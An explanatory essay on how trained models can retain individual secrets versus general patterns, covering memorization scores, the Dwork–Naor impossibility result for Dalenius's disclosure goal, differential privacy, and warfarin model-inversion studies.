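# Separating general knowledge from individual secrets in what models learn

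## Patterns, facts and single records: what a trained model can keep

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by fitting them to data. The data might be a hospital's table with one row for each patient or, for the language models behind chatbots, a large collection of web pages and books. Both consist of separate records, many of them by or about particular people. A model learns general regularities from these records, meaning patterns that hold across a population and that it could have learned without any particular person's record. It can also learn individual secrets, meaning facts about one person or source that nobody could predict from the rest of the data.

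A training method that kept general patterns and dropped individual secrets would be very useful. Whether one is possible depends partly on whether anyone can distinguish the two precisely, and there is real doubt about that. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of competing definitions of memorization, consider the border between general patterns and stored samples nearly impossible to draw. Other researchers have nonetheless proposed definitions that quantify the distinction, and some everyday examples show what those definitions have to capture.

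### Three things a model might learn

Suppose a model has learned that smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, that Paris is the capital of France, and that a certain private person has a certain phone number. How many records did it learn each of these from, and could it have predicted each one without those records?

The link between smoking and cancer shows up only when one compares rates across thousands of patients' rows. A single row gives one person's habits and diagnosis, which can't establish the link because many smokers never get cancer and some non-smokers do. Removing any one patient hardly changes the rates.

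A single sentence can fully state the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The fact is also arbitrary, since no one can work out "Paris" from the word "France" the way they can work out a sum. But an enormous number of documents state it, so losing any one of them makes no difference. Only a model trained on none of them would have to guess.

Even a single phone number is part general pattern and part secret. The number may appear on one web page or a handful. A model trained without those pages could still get the format right, and perhaps the area code, because those follow patterns across millions of numbers. It would have to guess the other seven digits, which have ten million possible combinations.

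Whether a fact is arbitrary is separate from how rarely it appears, as birthdays show. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define arbitrary facts as ones whose correct answers are random and independent of each other, so knowing all the others doesn't help with any one of them. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Einstein's birthday is no easier to deduce than a stranger's, but it appears in many documents, while the stranger's may appear only once, in an obituary.

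The simplest way to measure rarity is to count documents. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls a string "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can get the model to produce it and at most k training examples contain it. The definition counts documents rather than occurrences, so a phone number printed fifty times on one page and nowhere else has k = 1. The value of k is very large for the spelling of a common word, which nobody minds a model having, and small for a private person's name and number. For a city's zip code, k can be large or small, depending on how many pages mention the city.

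A low count doesn't show that the model got the string from the document, though. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That exact sentence may well be in the training data, but the model might have produced "John Doe" anyway because it is a stock placeholder. Showing that the string came from the document requires knowing what the model would have done if it had been trained without that document.

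### Training, learning and the memorization score

Answering that requires distinguishing training from learning, which everyday usage often blurs. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from statistical learning theory. Training means reducing a model's error on a finite dataset, such as the 10,000 patients in the hospital's table. Learning means reducing its expected error on the source the dataset came from, which includes future patients. A lookup table of all 10,000 rows would fit the dataset perfectly but be useless for a new patient.

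A model can store data and still learn from it. Usynin and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbor classifier works entirely by storing examples and looking up the closest match, and such a method can predict new cases. Finding stored data inside a model is therefore weak evidence that it has failed to learn general patterns. A better test is to remove an example, train the model again, and see what changes.

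Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned that test into a formula, for models that assign labels to examples:

> memorization score = (probability of a correct answer on the example when it was in the training data) − (probability of a correct answer on it when it was not)

The probabilities come from the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data start from different parameters and give slightly different models. Suppose a researcher trains a hundred models with the example included, and ninety label it correctly. The researcher then trains a hundred more without the example, and ten label it correctly. The score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed level, such as 0.5.

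Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate a high score with a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A model can fit the label if the photograph is in its training data, but no model would predict it otherwise. A stranger's birthday can also score high, because a model that hasn't seen the obituary and guesses at random is right about once in 365 tries. A low score can mean either that the model gets the example right with or without training on it (0.99 − 0.98), or that it never managed to fit the example (0.1 − 0.1).

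Feldman states that, on average over datasets, the mean memorization score equals the gap between a model's performance on training data and its performance on new data. Suppose a model gets all of its training examples right but only 70 percent of new cases. An example left out of training is a new case to the model. Averaged over all the examples, the probability of a correct answer is therefore 1.0 with the example in training and about 0.7 without it, which gives a mean score of about 0.3. The mean doesn't show which examples are responsible for the gap. Every example might score 0.3, or three in ten might score 1 and the rest 0.

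Text has no labels, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, replace "correct answer" with the share of words or word-pieces in a document that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. They borrow psychology's distinction between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events, and would like language models to have only semantic memory. They reason that if many documents share a text, removing one copy barely affects the model's predictions, so common knowledge gets a low memorization score and a rare detail gets a high one.

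Measuring any of this takes a lot of computation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate that scoring every example separately takes roughly n/σ² training runs, where n is the number of examples and σ is the acceptable statistical error. For 50,000 examples and an error of 0.1, that is five million runs. They instead train each model on a random portion of the data and use the same batch of models to score every example, by comparing the models trained on that example with those that weren't.

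The shortcut slightly changes the quantity being measured. If a private letter appears twice in the data, removing one copy leaves the other, and the strict score is near zero. But Zhang and colleagues train each model on a random quarter of the documents, so about three in four of the models that lack one copy also lack the other, and the same letter could score quite high.

Even this shortcut requires training hundreds of models, which is impractical for large commercial models. Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. They divide a continuation's likelihood after its own opening words by its average likelihood after other openings drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" is a fairly common continuation, unlike a phone number, so this seems a good way to filter out stock phrases. It seems less effective for well-known facts. "Paris" is far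 likelier after "The capital of France is" than after a random opening, so the ratio would be high even though no single document taught the model the answer.

### Cross-influence

The memorization score measures how a training example affects the model's answer about that same example. An example can also affect the model's answers about other things, which is called cross-influence. The cross-influence of example A on example B is defined in the same way, as the probability that the model is right about B when A was in the training data minus the probability that it is right about B when A was not.

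A collection of bird photographs might contain only one picture of a rare species. If models trained with that picture correctly name a second, unseen photograph of the species 70 percent of the time, and models trained without it do so 20 percent of the time, the first picture's cross-influence on the second is the difference, 0.5. Cross-influence is negative when an example makes models worse at recognizing others, as the cat labeled "chair" might do for other cats. A private phone number should have almost no cross-influence, since learning one person's number doesn't help a model predict a neighbor's.

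Together, the two measures indicate much of what a model would lose if an example were removed from its training data. If the example has a high memorization score and no cross-influence, a model trained without it loses only that one answer. The phone number appears to be such a case. The model may well memorize the bird photograph as a single record too, but the photograph is also its only example of a species, so a method that prevented the memorization of single records would also prevent the model from learning the species. Feldman argues that for some kinds of data, accurate prediction requires this sort of memorization. An ordinary patient's row in the smoking table would score close to zero on both measures, so removing it would change almost nothing.

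### About one person, from one source, or dangerous

Both measures apply to examples, but people mostly worry about facts. A fact can be about one person, come from one source, or be harmful, in almost any combination.

| Fact | About one person? | Known from one source? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private phone number on a single web page | Yes | Yes | Mainly to its owner |
| Einstein's birthday | Yes | No | No |
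| The zip code of a hamlet that one page mentions | No | Yes | No |
| A company credit card number in hundreds of staff emails | No | No | To the company |
| A weapon recipe spread across many technical papers | No | No | To the public |

None of these columns corresponds to secrecy in the everyday sense. The phone number that Carlini and colleagues use as their example was already public, because its owner had put it online as a contact for a software project. The researchers object that a model could repeat it in a very different setting. Their objection follows a view of privacy called contextual integrity, under which the harm comes from moving information out of the setting where someone shared it.

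The company card is the opposite case, a real secret that appears many times in the data. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, use it to argue that repetition doesn't make information public. They also cite the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that some 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publication. In their view, no set number of people sharing information makes it stop being sensitive.

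This is a serious problem for using the memorization score to find secrets. If hundreds of emails contain the card number, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so each scores near zero. The score misses the card number for the same reason it excludes Paris. Carlini and colleagues accept that widely repeated strings can be sensitive (they mention the name of an unreleased product), but concentrate on rare ones because those are more likely to be harmful. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not define a secret.

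A record can also belong to someone other than the person it describes. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, an employee emails a coworker the social security number of the employee's wife, who doesn't work at the company. In another, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob passes it on to Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would not remove the news of her divorce from Bob's messages.

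These distinctions matter because people want the separation for different reasons, one of which is privacy. In November 2026 Daniel Walker reported, in Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months after Gemini and ChatGPT gave out the engineer's number as the number for pharmacies and other businesses. Better training helps only if the number came from memorized text, since a chatbot can also take a number from a live web search or make one up. The best-known remedy for memorized records is differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one unit of data, such as a record, barely changes the probability of any result.

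Another reason is deletion. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and some invoke it after a company has already trained a model on their data. The company could retrain from scratch without those records, but this is slow and expensive for a large model. This has led to interest in untraining, which means removing the influence of specific examples from a finished model. Untraining works on records, so it would remove the influence of Alice's messages but not Bob's.

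Developers who worry about misuse have a different goal. They want a model that won't help anyone build a biological or chemical weapon, regardless of who wrote the relevant documents or how many there are. Removing one paper would leave the instructions in all the others, so these developers need unlearning, which means removing a whole concept or ability given only some samples of it.

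## The height example: why useful data cannot hide everything about a person

Government statisticians faced a version of this problem decades before anyone trained a language model. A census office wants to publish general patterns in a population without revealing secrets about individual residents. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a test for whether a publication reveals such secrets, and computer scientists later proved that, in general, useful publications can't pass it.

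### Dalenius's goal

By Dalenius's definition, a disclosure occurs whenever a published statistic lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), which reprints the definition, shows that it can cover even people who were not surveyed and facts the survey did not collect.

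In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) recast the definition as the goal that access to a statistical database should teach nothing about an individual that one couldn't learn without access. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that only what the database adds to existing information counts against this goal, so people who post their personal details on the web can't blame the census for disclosing them.

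Dalenius did not expect anyone to meet the goal in full. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024) quote his 1977 remark in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk* that, arguably, "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics". The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology warned that a zero-risk rule would end a large proportion of agencies' releases at the time. Computer scientists independently arrived at much the same goal and took it more literally. In *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, Dwork and Smith (2009) recall that, before they knew of Dalenius's paper, they tried to prove that access to a database doesn't help an attacker compromise anyone's privacy. They couldn't prove it for an attacker with arbitrary auxiliary information, meaning anything the attacker knows from other sources.

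Taken literally, the goal of revealing nothing about any person rules out useful data. A release that reveals nothing at all about any one record must come out the same whatever that record contains. Changing the records one at a time therefore never changes the release, even once every record in the database is different. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* concludes that a release that reveals nothing about individuals also reveals nothing about the database.

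Dwork makes the same point with an attacker who believes that everyone has two left feet. A database that corrects this belief changes the attacker's view of every person in it, but this doesn't seem to harm anyone's privacy. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) gives a more realistic example. In the 2020 census, 90 percent of Maine's population was non-Hispanic white, and anyone who knows this can better guess a particular resident's race and ethnicity.

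So far the goal has only seemed too strict. The height example shows that even if we permit harmless shifts of this kind, we still can't rule out every release that exposes a particular person's secret.

### Terry Gross and the average Lithuanian woman

Suppose a person's exact height is a sensitive fact, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that "Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman" (Gross is an American radio interviewer). If the Lithuanian average in the database is 66 inches, the attacker can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. Someone who has heard the remark but can't use the database, and has no other way to find the average, learns relatively little.

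The attack works even if Gross's record is deleted from the database or was never collected, because the attacker only needs a fact about Lithuanian women. That fact is a general regularity, which is the kind of information the database exists to publish.

Dwork and Naor prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a hint like this one for every useful database, so the height example is not a special case.

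### The parts of the proof

The proof replaces heights and remarks with strings of 1s and 0s. It also has to define usefulness, because a database that publishes nothing, or only noise, reveals nothing. Dwork and Naor assume a **utility vector**, a fixed-length string of answers to yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether more than half of the patients over seventy have high blood pressure. Users should be able to learn most of the answers from the database but not predict them beforehand.

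A **privacy breach** is also a string, such as a code for one patient's diagnosis. The proof does not define what counts as a breach, but assumes that some fixed test can check a proposed string against the real database and accept or reject it. For the test to be meaningful, a breach must be hard to guess from general knowledge of the population but possible to find with the full database.

The hint is a string produced by an **auxiliary-information generator**, a procedure that takes the whole database as input. Both the **adversary**, or attacker, and the **simulator** receive the hint. The adversary can also use the database, through whatever protections its keepers have put in place. The simulator can't, so it models the "without access" condition in Dalenius's goal. If the adversary can produce a breach and the simulator can't, the breach depends on access to the database.

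The remaining task is to build a hint that lets the adversary recover the secret but is useless to the simulator. The proof does this by encrypting the secret, using the database's answers as the key.

### Turning statistics into a key

An encryption key has to be unpredictable, but a database's answers may be only partly unpredictable. The proof measures their unpredictability by min-entropy, which depends on how likely the best guess is to be right. If the most likely value has probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p) bits. Four fair coin tosses have sixteen equally likely outcomes, so p is 1/16 and the min-entropy is 4 bits. If a list of a hundred answers comes out one particular way half the time, its min-entropy is only 1 bit, however varied the other outcomes are.

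The same measure shows how much the remark about Gross reveals by itself. If the most likely whole-inch value for the Lithuanian average has a 20 percent chance of being right, the average has about 2.3 bits of min-entropy. Someone who knows only the remark can guess Gross's height correctly one time in five.

A randomness extractor uses a seed, a set of random bits that can be public, to turn a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that is almost perfectly random. If the string is a list of yes/no answers, the seed might select answers 3, 8 and 11, and the extractor would output 1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and 0 otherwise. If any one of those answers is as unpredictable as a coin toss given the other two, so is the output. More random selections give more bits, which together stay close to random as long as their number is somewhat below the min-entropy of the original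 string. Anyone with the answers and the seed can recompute the bits, but someone with only the seed can't predict them.

The extracted bits then serve as a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Suppose the secret is 1011, representing one of sixteen possible diagnoses, and the extractor has produced 0110. The generator compares the two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

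| | |
|---|---|
| Secret | 1011 |
| Pad extracted from the database's answers | 0110 |
| Published hint | 1101 |

The simulator receives 1101, which doesn't narrow down the diagnosis. If the diagnosis were 0000, the pad would have been 1101, and if it were 1111, the pad would have been 0010. Each of the sixteen possible diagnoses fits exactly one pad, and all pads are equally likely, so each diagnosis remains as likely as it was before.

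The adversary gets the answers from the database, applies the extractor with the published seed and obtains 0110. Comparing 0110 with 1101 bit by bit gives 1011, the diagnosis. In the height example, the Lithuanian average is the pad, "two inches shorter" is the hint, and subtraction replaces the bit-by-bit comparison.

### Why noise doesn't help

Many protected databases add random noise to their answers, which seems to break this scheme. The generator can't know which noisy answers the adversary will see, and an ordinary extractor may produce a very different pad if even one answer changes.

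Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which produces the same pad from any two strings that are close enough to each other. It can be built with an error-correcting code, such as one that simply repeats each bit five times. Suppose the generator queries the protected database and gets the five answers 01101. To share one random bit, 1, it writes the bit as 11111 and publishes 10010, which has a 1 in each place where the two strings differ. The adversary queries the database separately and gets 01001, with one answer changed by the noise. Comparing that with 10010 in the same way gives 11011, which is mostly 1s, so the bit must be 1. A person without the answers can't tell whether 10010 came from a 1 and the answers 01101, or from a 0 and the answers 10010.

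The published string is a clue about the database's answers and might conceivably expose a secret by itself, so the generator computes it from a trial run of the protected database rather than from the true answers. Any user could compute the same kind of string from such a run, and the proof assumes that users can't find a secret without a hint.

The fuzzy version needs more min-entropy because the published string uses some of it, but the conclusion is the same. Adding noise still can't achieve Dalenius's goal if most answers stay right, and adding enough to make the answers useless would defeat the purpose of the database.

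### What the theorem requires

Formally, the theorem concerns the gap between two probabilities:

> (probability that the adversary, with the hint and the database, produces a breach) − (probability that the simulator, with only the hint, produces one)

In the version without noise, the gap is at least 1 minus the sum of four small numbers: the chance that the database contains no secret of the required length, the chance that someone could find a secret from the database without a hint, the extractor's error, and 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length of the secret in bits.

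The utility vector must have a min-entropy of at least 3l bits, plus a margin that depends on the extractor's error. The pad is l bits long and needs l of those bits. The other 2l are needed because the secret can reveal something about the answers, since one patient's diagnosis counts toward the hospital's totals. Dwork and Naor show that, except for a few rare secrets, knowing the secret reduces the min-entropy by at most 2l bits.

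A 20-bit secret can single out one possibility in about a million. With an extractor error of roughly one in a thousand, the margin is another 20 bits, so 80 bits of min-entropy are enough, which seems a modest amount for a detailed set of tables. If the first two of the four small numbers are 1 percent each, the adversary succeeds at least 99 percent of the time and the simulator at most about 1.1 percent.

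The theorem doesn't apply to a database that lets users find secrets without a hint, but such a database is already leaking them. A more promising way to avoid the theorem is to publish only what people could have predicted, though few people would have much use for that database.

### How much the theorem shows

Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" and say the result is no reason to abandon the study of disclosure. The generator has read the entire database, knows the secret and builds the hint on purpose. An insider in that position could tell the attacker the diagnosis directly. The theorem proves that a suitable hint exists, but not how often such hints circulate or how often an attacker would recognize one.

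Summaries of the theorem sometimes obscure this. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an informal version in which any release of non-trivial information violates Dalenius's goal for "some auxiliary information distribution", and the word "some" is easy to overlook. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) states more carefully that no limit on what attackers can infer holds for every possible set of auxiliary information, but limits may exist for specific sets.

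Dwork and Smith concede that the height parable is contrived, but they still consider protection against arbitrary auxiliary information essential because real attacks have used such varied sources. Dwork describes one attack that identified the records of the governor of Massachusetts by linking voter registrations to supposedly anonymous medical data, which still contained each patient's birth date, sex and zip code. This is good evidence that outside information is dangerous, but weaker evidence for the situation in the theorem, because the attack relied on matching individual records, while the height example needs only an average.

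The attack also takes little computation. If the generator can find a secret efficiently, it and the adversary need to do little more than simulate the normal operation of the database.

In the main later reply, *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) dispute what should count as a breach. They observe that the proof requires the published answers to have more min-entropy than the secret. They propose publishing only features of the data with very low min-entropy, which someone who knew the true population distribution could have predicted. For example, the average height of a large random sample and the height of the first person in it are both estimates of the population's average height. They would publish only the sample average, because the population almost fully determines it.

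Some questions would then need no noise at all. If between 30 and 70 percent of a population are women, a random sample of 1,000 people is virtually certain to include more than 100 women, so confirming this reveals almost nothing about anyone.

Under this approach, Gross's privacy has not been breached, because an attacker who already knew the distribution of women's heights could have worked out her height from the remark. Saeidian and colleagues prove that their method prevents anyone from becoming certain of a feature whose min-entropy is above a chosen level, whatever they believed beforehand. This is an attractive way to separate general regularities from individual secrets, but it changes Dalenius's comparison, which was with what people could really learn without the database. A real attacker may not know the Lithuanian average until the database supplies it, and would then learn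 Gross's height.

### Why encryption escapes the problem

Cryptographers routinely achieve a goal that looks almost identical to Dalenius's. Under semantic security, the standard requirement for encryption, an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message can learn nothing about its contents that they couldn't have learned without it. It is puzzling at first that this is possible for messages but impossible for databases.

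In *Differential Privacy*, which contains an earlier version of the proof, Dwork traces the difference to usefulness. An encrypted message has to be useful to its recipient, who holds the decryption key, and should be useless to an eavesdropper, who doesn't. In a statistical database, the attacker is one of the users, and no key distinguishes the attacker from honest users.

The proof depends on the generator having read the database, which lets it predict roughly what users will learn and use their answers as a shared key. A generator given only the fact that someone is about to encrypt a 0 or a 1 cannot predict the scrambled text the eavesdropper will see, so it has nothing to build a key from.

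Encrypting the stored data wouldn't help either. Dwork gives the example of a medical database that answers two questions: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether X has the trait. Encryption would only keep out people who aren't users, and here a user learns about X from answers the database is meant to give.

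### The "no free lunch" theorem

The Dwork–Naor attack relies on a hint, and it works even when everyone starts with the same correct beliefs about the population. In 2011 Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved a separate result, the "no free lunch" theorem, which needs no hint. Saeidian and colleagues explain that it concerns guarantees meant to hold under every possible assumption about where the data came from.

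A guarantee that protects each person against every conceivable attacker leaves the data almost useless. Any two different databases, A and B, must differ in at least one person's record, say Bob's. An attacker could have grounds to believe that the real database is almost certainly either A or B, and would then learn Bob's record by telling them apart. The guarantee therefore has to make A and B look nearly the same. This applies to every pair of databases, so a hospital where nobody has cancer must give almost the same answers as one where everybody does. If no answer can be more than 1.1 times as likely from one hospital as from the other, a user who starts with even odds can never become more than about 52 percent confident of which hospital it is.

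An attacker could plausibly hold beliefs like these, because people's records often depend on each other. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give the example of a medical database in which Bob's data perfectly matches that of many other patients. A count that barely depends on any single patient can then reveal Bob's condition, because all the matching records change the count together.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that beliefs about how records relate to each other can help an attacker infer private information, just as strange remarks can in Dwork and Naor's result. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume something about the data or the attacker, or promise less than full protection against inference.

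### What follows for trained models

Neither theorem is about machine learning, so applying them to a trained model requires an inference, though a fairly direct one. Dwork and Naor's result covers any procedure that takes in a database and gives out useful information, whether as a publication or as answers to questions. Training takes in a dataset and produces a model that people can question. If the model reliably gives enough answers that people couldn't otherwise predict, those answers can serve as a pad.

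If an attacker hears that Maria's alarm code is the year a certain village bridge opened, a model that has learned the village's history can supply the year. No training record need mention Maria, so there may be nothing about her to filter out beforehand or delete later. The memorization score wouldn't flag a problem either if dozens of pages give the year. But if the attacker could easily have found one of those pages, the model has added only convenience, which would not count against it under Dalenius's comparison.

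Therefore, no training method can guarantee that a model will never help anyone discover a secret about a person, unless it makes the model useless. This means we can't separate general knowledge from individual secrets by asking whether the model improves anyone's guesses about a person.

The theorem does not imply that a model must memorize phone numbers, or that a training method can't limit the influence of a particular record. Dwork and Naor's response to the problem, differential privacy, compares outcomes with and without a person's record. By that standard, the database did not violate Gross's privacy, because the attack never used Gross's record.

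## Smokers, warfarin patients and census surnames: inference without the person's own record

Differential privacy turns the comparison with and without a person's record into a formula. Someone runs a partly random procedure on a database and gets an output, which could be a table of statistics or a trained model. Take two databases, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. In Dwork and Smith's statement of the definition, a procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

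> Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy budget, and S can stand for any outcome that someone might fear. Suppose a hospital's published statistics, computed without one patient's record, have a 1 percent chance of leading an insurer to turn that patient down. At ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so adding the record can raise the chance to at most about 1.105 percent. The condition also holds with x and x′ swapped, so the chance can't fall below about 0.905 percent.

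A larger ε gives a much weaker guarantee. At ε = 1.1, a 1 percent risk could rise to 3 percent. At ε = 5, the multiplier is 148, so the guarantee puts no limit on a 1 percent risk. Dwork and Smith have in mind values between 0.01 and about 1.1, and they call the choice essentially a social question.

The limit is on the ratio of the two probabilities. A limit on their difference would let a hospital pick one patient at random out of a million and publish that patient's complete file, because each patient's risk would rise by only one in a million. The chosen patient would still lose all medical privacy. A limit on the ratio rules this out, because a file that could never appear without the patient's record can't appear with it either.

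### How noise hides one record

The standard way to satisfy the condition for a count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 people at ε = 0.1. The noise doesn't grow with the database, so an error of 14 changes the share of smokers by about 0.14 percentage points in a hospital with 10,000 patients, but by 70 points on a ward of 20. The noise therefore mostly hides facts that rest on one record but preserves patterns that many records support. Repeated questions weaken this protection, because if an agency answers q questions with a budget of ε each, the whole series has a budget of up to qε.

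Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, most of them from the US Census Bureau, illustrate why randomness helps in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). They imagine an agency that publishes the number of 52-year-old women in its data, which is 523 with Jessie's record and 522 without it. What 523 reveals about Jessie depends on what the reader already knows, and they suggest that experts would disagree about how to work it out. If the agency adds random noise, either database can produce either number, and the differential privacy formula limits how much likelier each number is with Jessie's record than without it, whatever the reader already knows.

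The same formula limits the memorization score, since "the trained model answers this example correctly" is one of the outcomes S can stand for. The condition applies to both right and wrong answers, so at ε = 0.1 the largest possible gap in the chance of a correct answer is between about 47.5 percent without the example and 52.5 percent with it. No example could then score above 0.05, far below Feldman's suggested threshold of 0.5.

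For a group of c people, the multiplier becomes exp(εc). At ε = 0.1, the records of ten people together can raise a 1 percent chance to about 2.7 percent, and the records of fifty can raise it by a factor of up to 148. Dwork and Smith note that the same bound covers one person who contributes several records. If each email counts as one record, the company credit card number that appears in 300 staff emails has a multiplier of exp(30), so the guarantee gives it no meaningful protection.

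### A smoker who never joined the study

Differential privacy thus replaces Dalenius's comparison of before and after a release with a comparison of two releases, one made with the person's record and the other without it or with an unrelated record in its place. The usual example is smoking. Kifer and colleagues describe a large American study, completed in 1972, that established the link between smoking and cancer. Anyone who now sees a young chain smoker, born after the study ended, can infer a raised risk of lung cancer, and an insurer may charge that smoker more. By Dalenius's standard, the study has disclosed something about the smoker, even though it can't have used the smoker's data. The inference would be equally good if the smoker had been old enough to take part and had declined.

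Kifer and colleagues conclude that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's own information caused it. They describe differential privacy as a way to measure that causal effect by swapping one record for another and seeing what changes.

This draws a fairly precise line between general regularities and individual secrets. Anything people could learn equally well without a given record is not that record's secret. The distinction depends on where the information came from, not on how much the inference hurts, so the smoker's premiums go up whether or not the smoker's own record was in the data. Two disputes, one over patients' genes and the other over voters' ethnicity, concern whether this is an acceptable way to define privacy.

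### Guessing genes from a warfarin dose

Warfarin is a drug that reduces blood clotting. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the variation comes from two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from these genes, age, height, weight and other details.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether someone could use such a model's output to infer its inputs. Their data came from an international consortium that had collected patients' records at 21 sites in nine countries. They fitted a simple linear model to 2,644 patients and kept 853 others for validation.

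The attacker has the model and knows a patient's stable warfarin dose, some background such as age and race, and how common each value of each characteristic is among patients. To guess the VKORC1 genotype, which has three possible values, the attacker runs the model on each value together with the patient's known details, trying the plausible values of any missing details. A combination gets more weight the closer the model's predicted dose is to the real one and the more common its values are. The attacker guesses the genotype with the most total weight. Fredrikson and colleagues call this **model inversion**.

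Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is right for about 36 percent of patients. Model inversion was right for about 58 percent, only about 5 points below a model the researchers had trained specifically to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, neither model inversion nor the trained model did better than always guessing the most common variant, which is right for 75 percent of patients.

The researchers then trained versions of the dosing model with differential privacy. At ε of 1 or less, the attack on VKORC1 was at most about 5 points better than the baseline. At ε of 20 or more, the private models were nearly as easy to invert as the ordinary one.

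To find out how the protection might harm patients, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial. They drew patients from the validation group and gave each a starting dose in one of three ways: a fixed 10 milligrams, a dose based on the ordinary genetic model, or a dose based on a private model. Simulated blood tests guided later dose adjustments, and the researchers estimated each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death from the simulated clotting of their blood.

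With ε of 5 or less, patients dosed by the private models faced higher risks than patients on the fixed dose, up to 1.26 times as high. The private models seemed to help only at ε of about 20 or more, where they gave little privacy. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that no available value of ε gave both acceptable treatment and genetic privacy, and suggested that restricting access to a model may be the best option when the two goals conflict.

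### Better privacy, easier inversion

OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. The general reply to such attacks is that they mostly exploit scientific facts about the population. The gene VKORC1 affects how much warfarin people need, so anyone who knows the relationship and a patient's dose can make a decent guess at their variant of the gene, whether or not that patient was in the study.

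Fredrikson and colleagues' figures largely support this. Their attack was about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the validation patients, whose records the model had never used. This gap is a real leak from individual records, and it persisted on average when the researchers redrew the groups 100 times. But the attack improved on the baseline by 22 points in total, so it would have achieved roughly 19 of those points even for people who had contributed no data. At ε of 1 or less, the gap was no longer detectable, which is the protection that differential privacy is designed to provide.

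Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), two of whom worked on the original study, provide stronger evidence in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*. They fitted the dosing model to the same data with a different private method, which finds the best coefficients under a constraint and then adds noise to them. This method produced accurate models even at ε = 0.1, where the older one had failed at ε = 5. The simulated risks of death, bleeding and stroke were also much smaller. The health risks in the first study therefore seem to have come largely from a crude algorithm rather than from differential privacy itself.

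But the more accurate private models were also easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, the new method reduced the mean squared error of the predicted dose from 22.57 to 1.82, and the attack's accuracy rose from 35 to 45 percent. These figures are for a version tuned directly on the training data, which is not strictly private, but a properly private version gave similar results. Wu and colleagues measured the attack on validation patients, so its improvement can't have come from those patients' records.

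They also explain why this should happen in general. Suppose the best possible dosing model allows inversion because it captures how the gene affects the dose, and inversion gets easier as a model approaches that ideal. Then any improvement in a private training method that brings its models closer to the ideal will make the attack more effective. More data has the same effect, because a given ε then requires less noise. In one test at ε = 0.5, training on 90 percent of the available data instead of 10 percent raised the attack's accuracy from 36 to 40 percent.

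The noisy models in the first study thus seem to have protected genotypes mainly because they predicted warfarin doses poorly. Wu and colleagues say that their result is irrelevant to someone who cares only about differential privacy, but they also mention that some medical professionals worry about the attack.

### Comparisons that can separate the explanations

Two comparisons help show why an attack on a model succeeds. A researcher can run the attack on people whose records were in the training data and on similar people whose records weren't. If it works better on the first group, the model retains information from individual records. The researcher can also compare the attack with the best guesses an attacker could make without the model. The model helped the attacker only if the attack beats those guesses, and even then it may have revealed only facts about the population.

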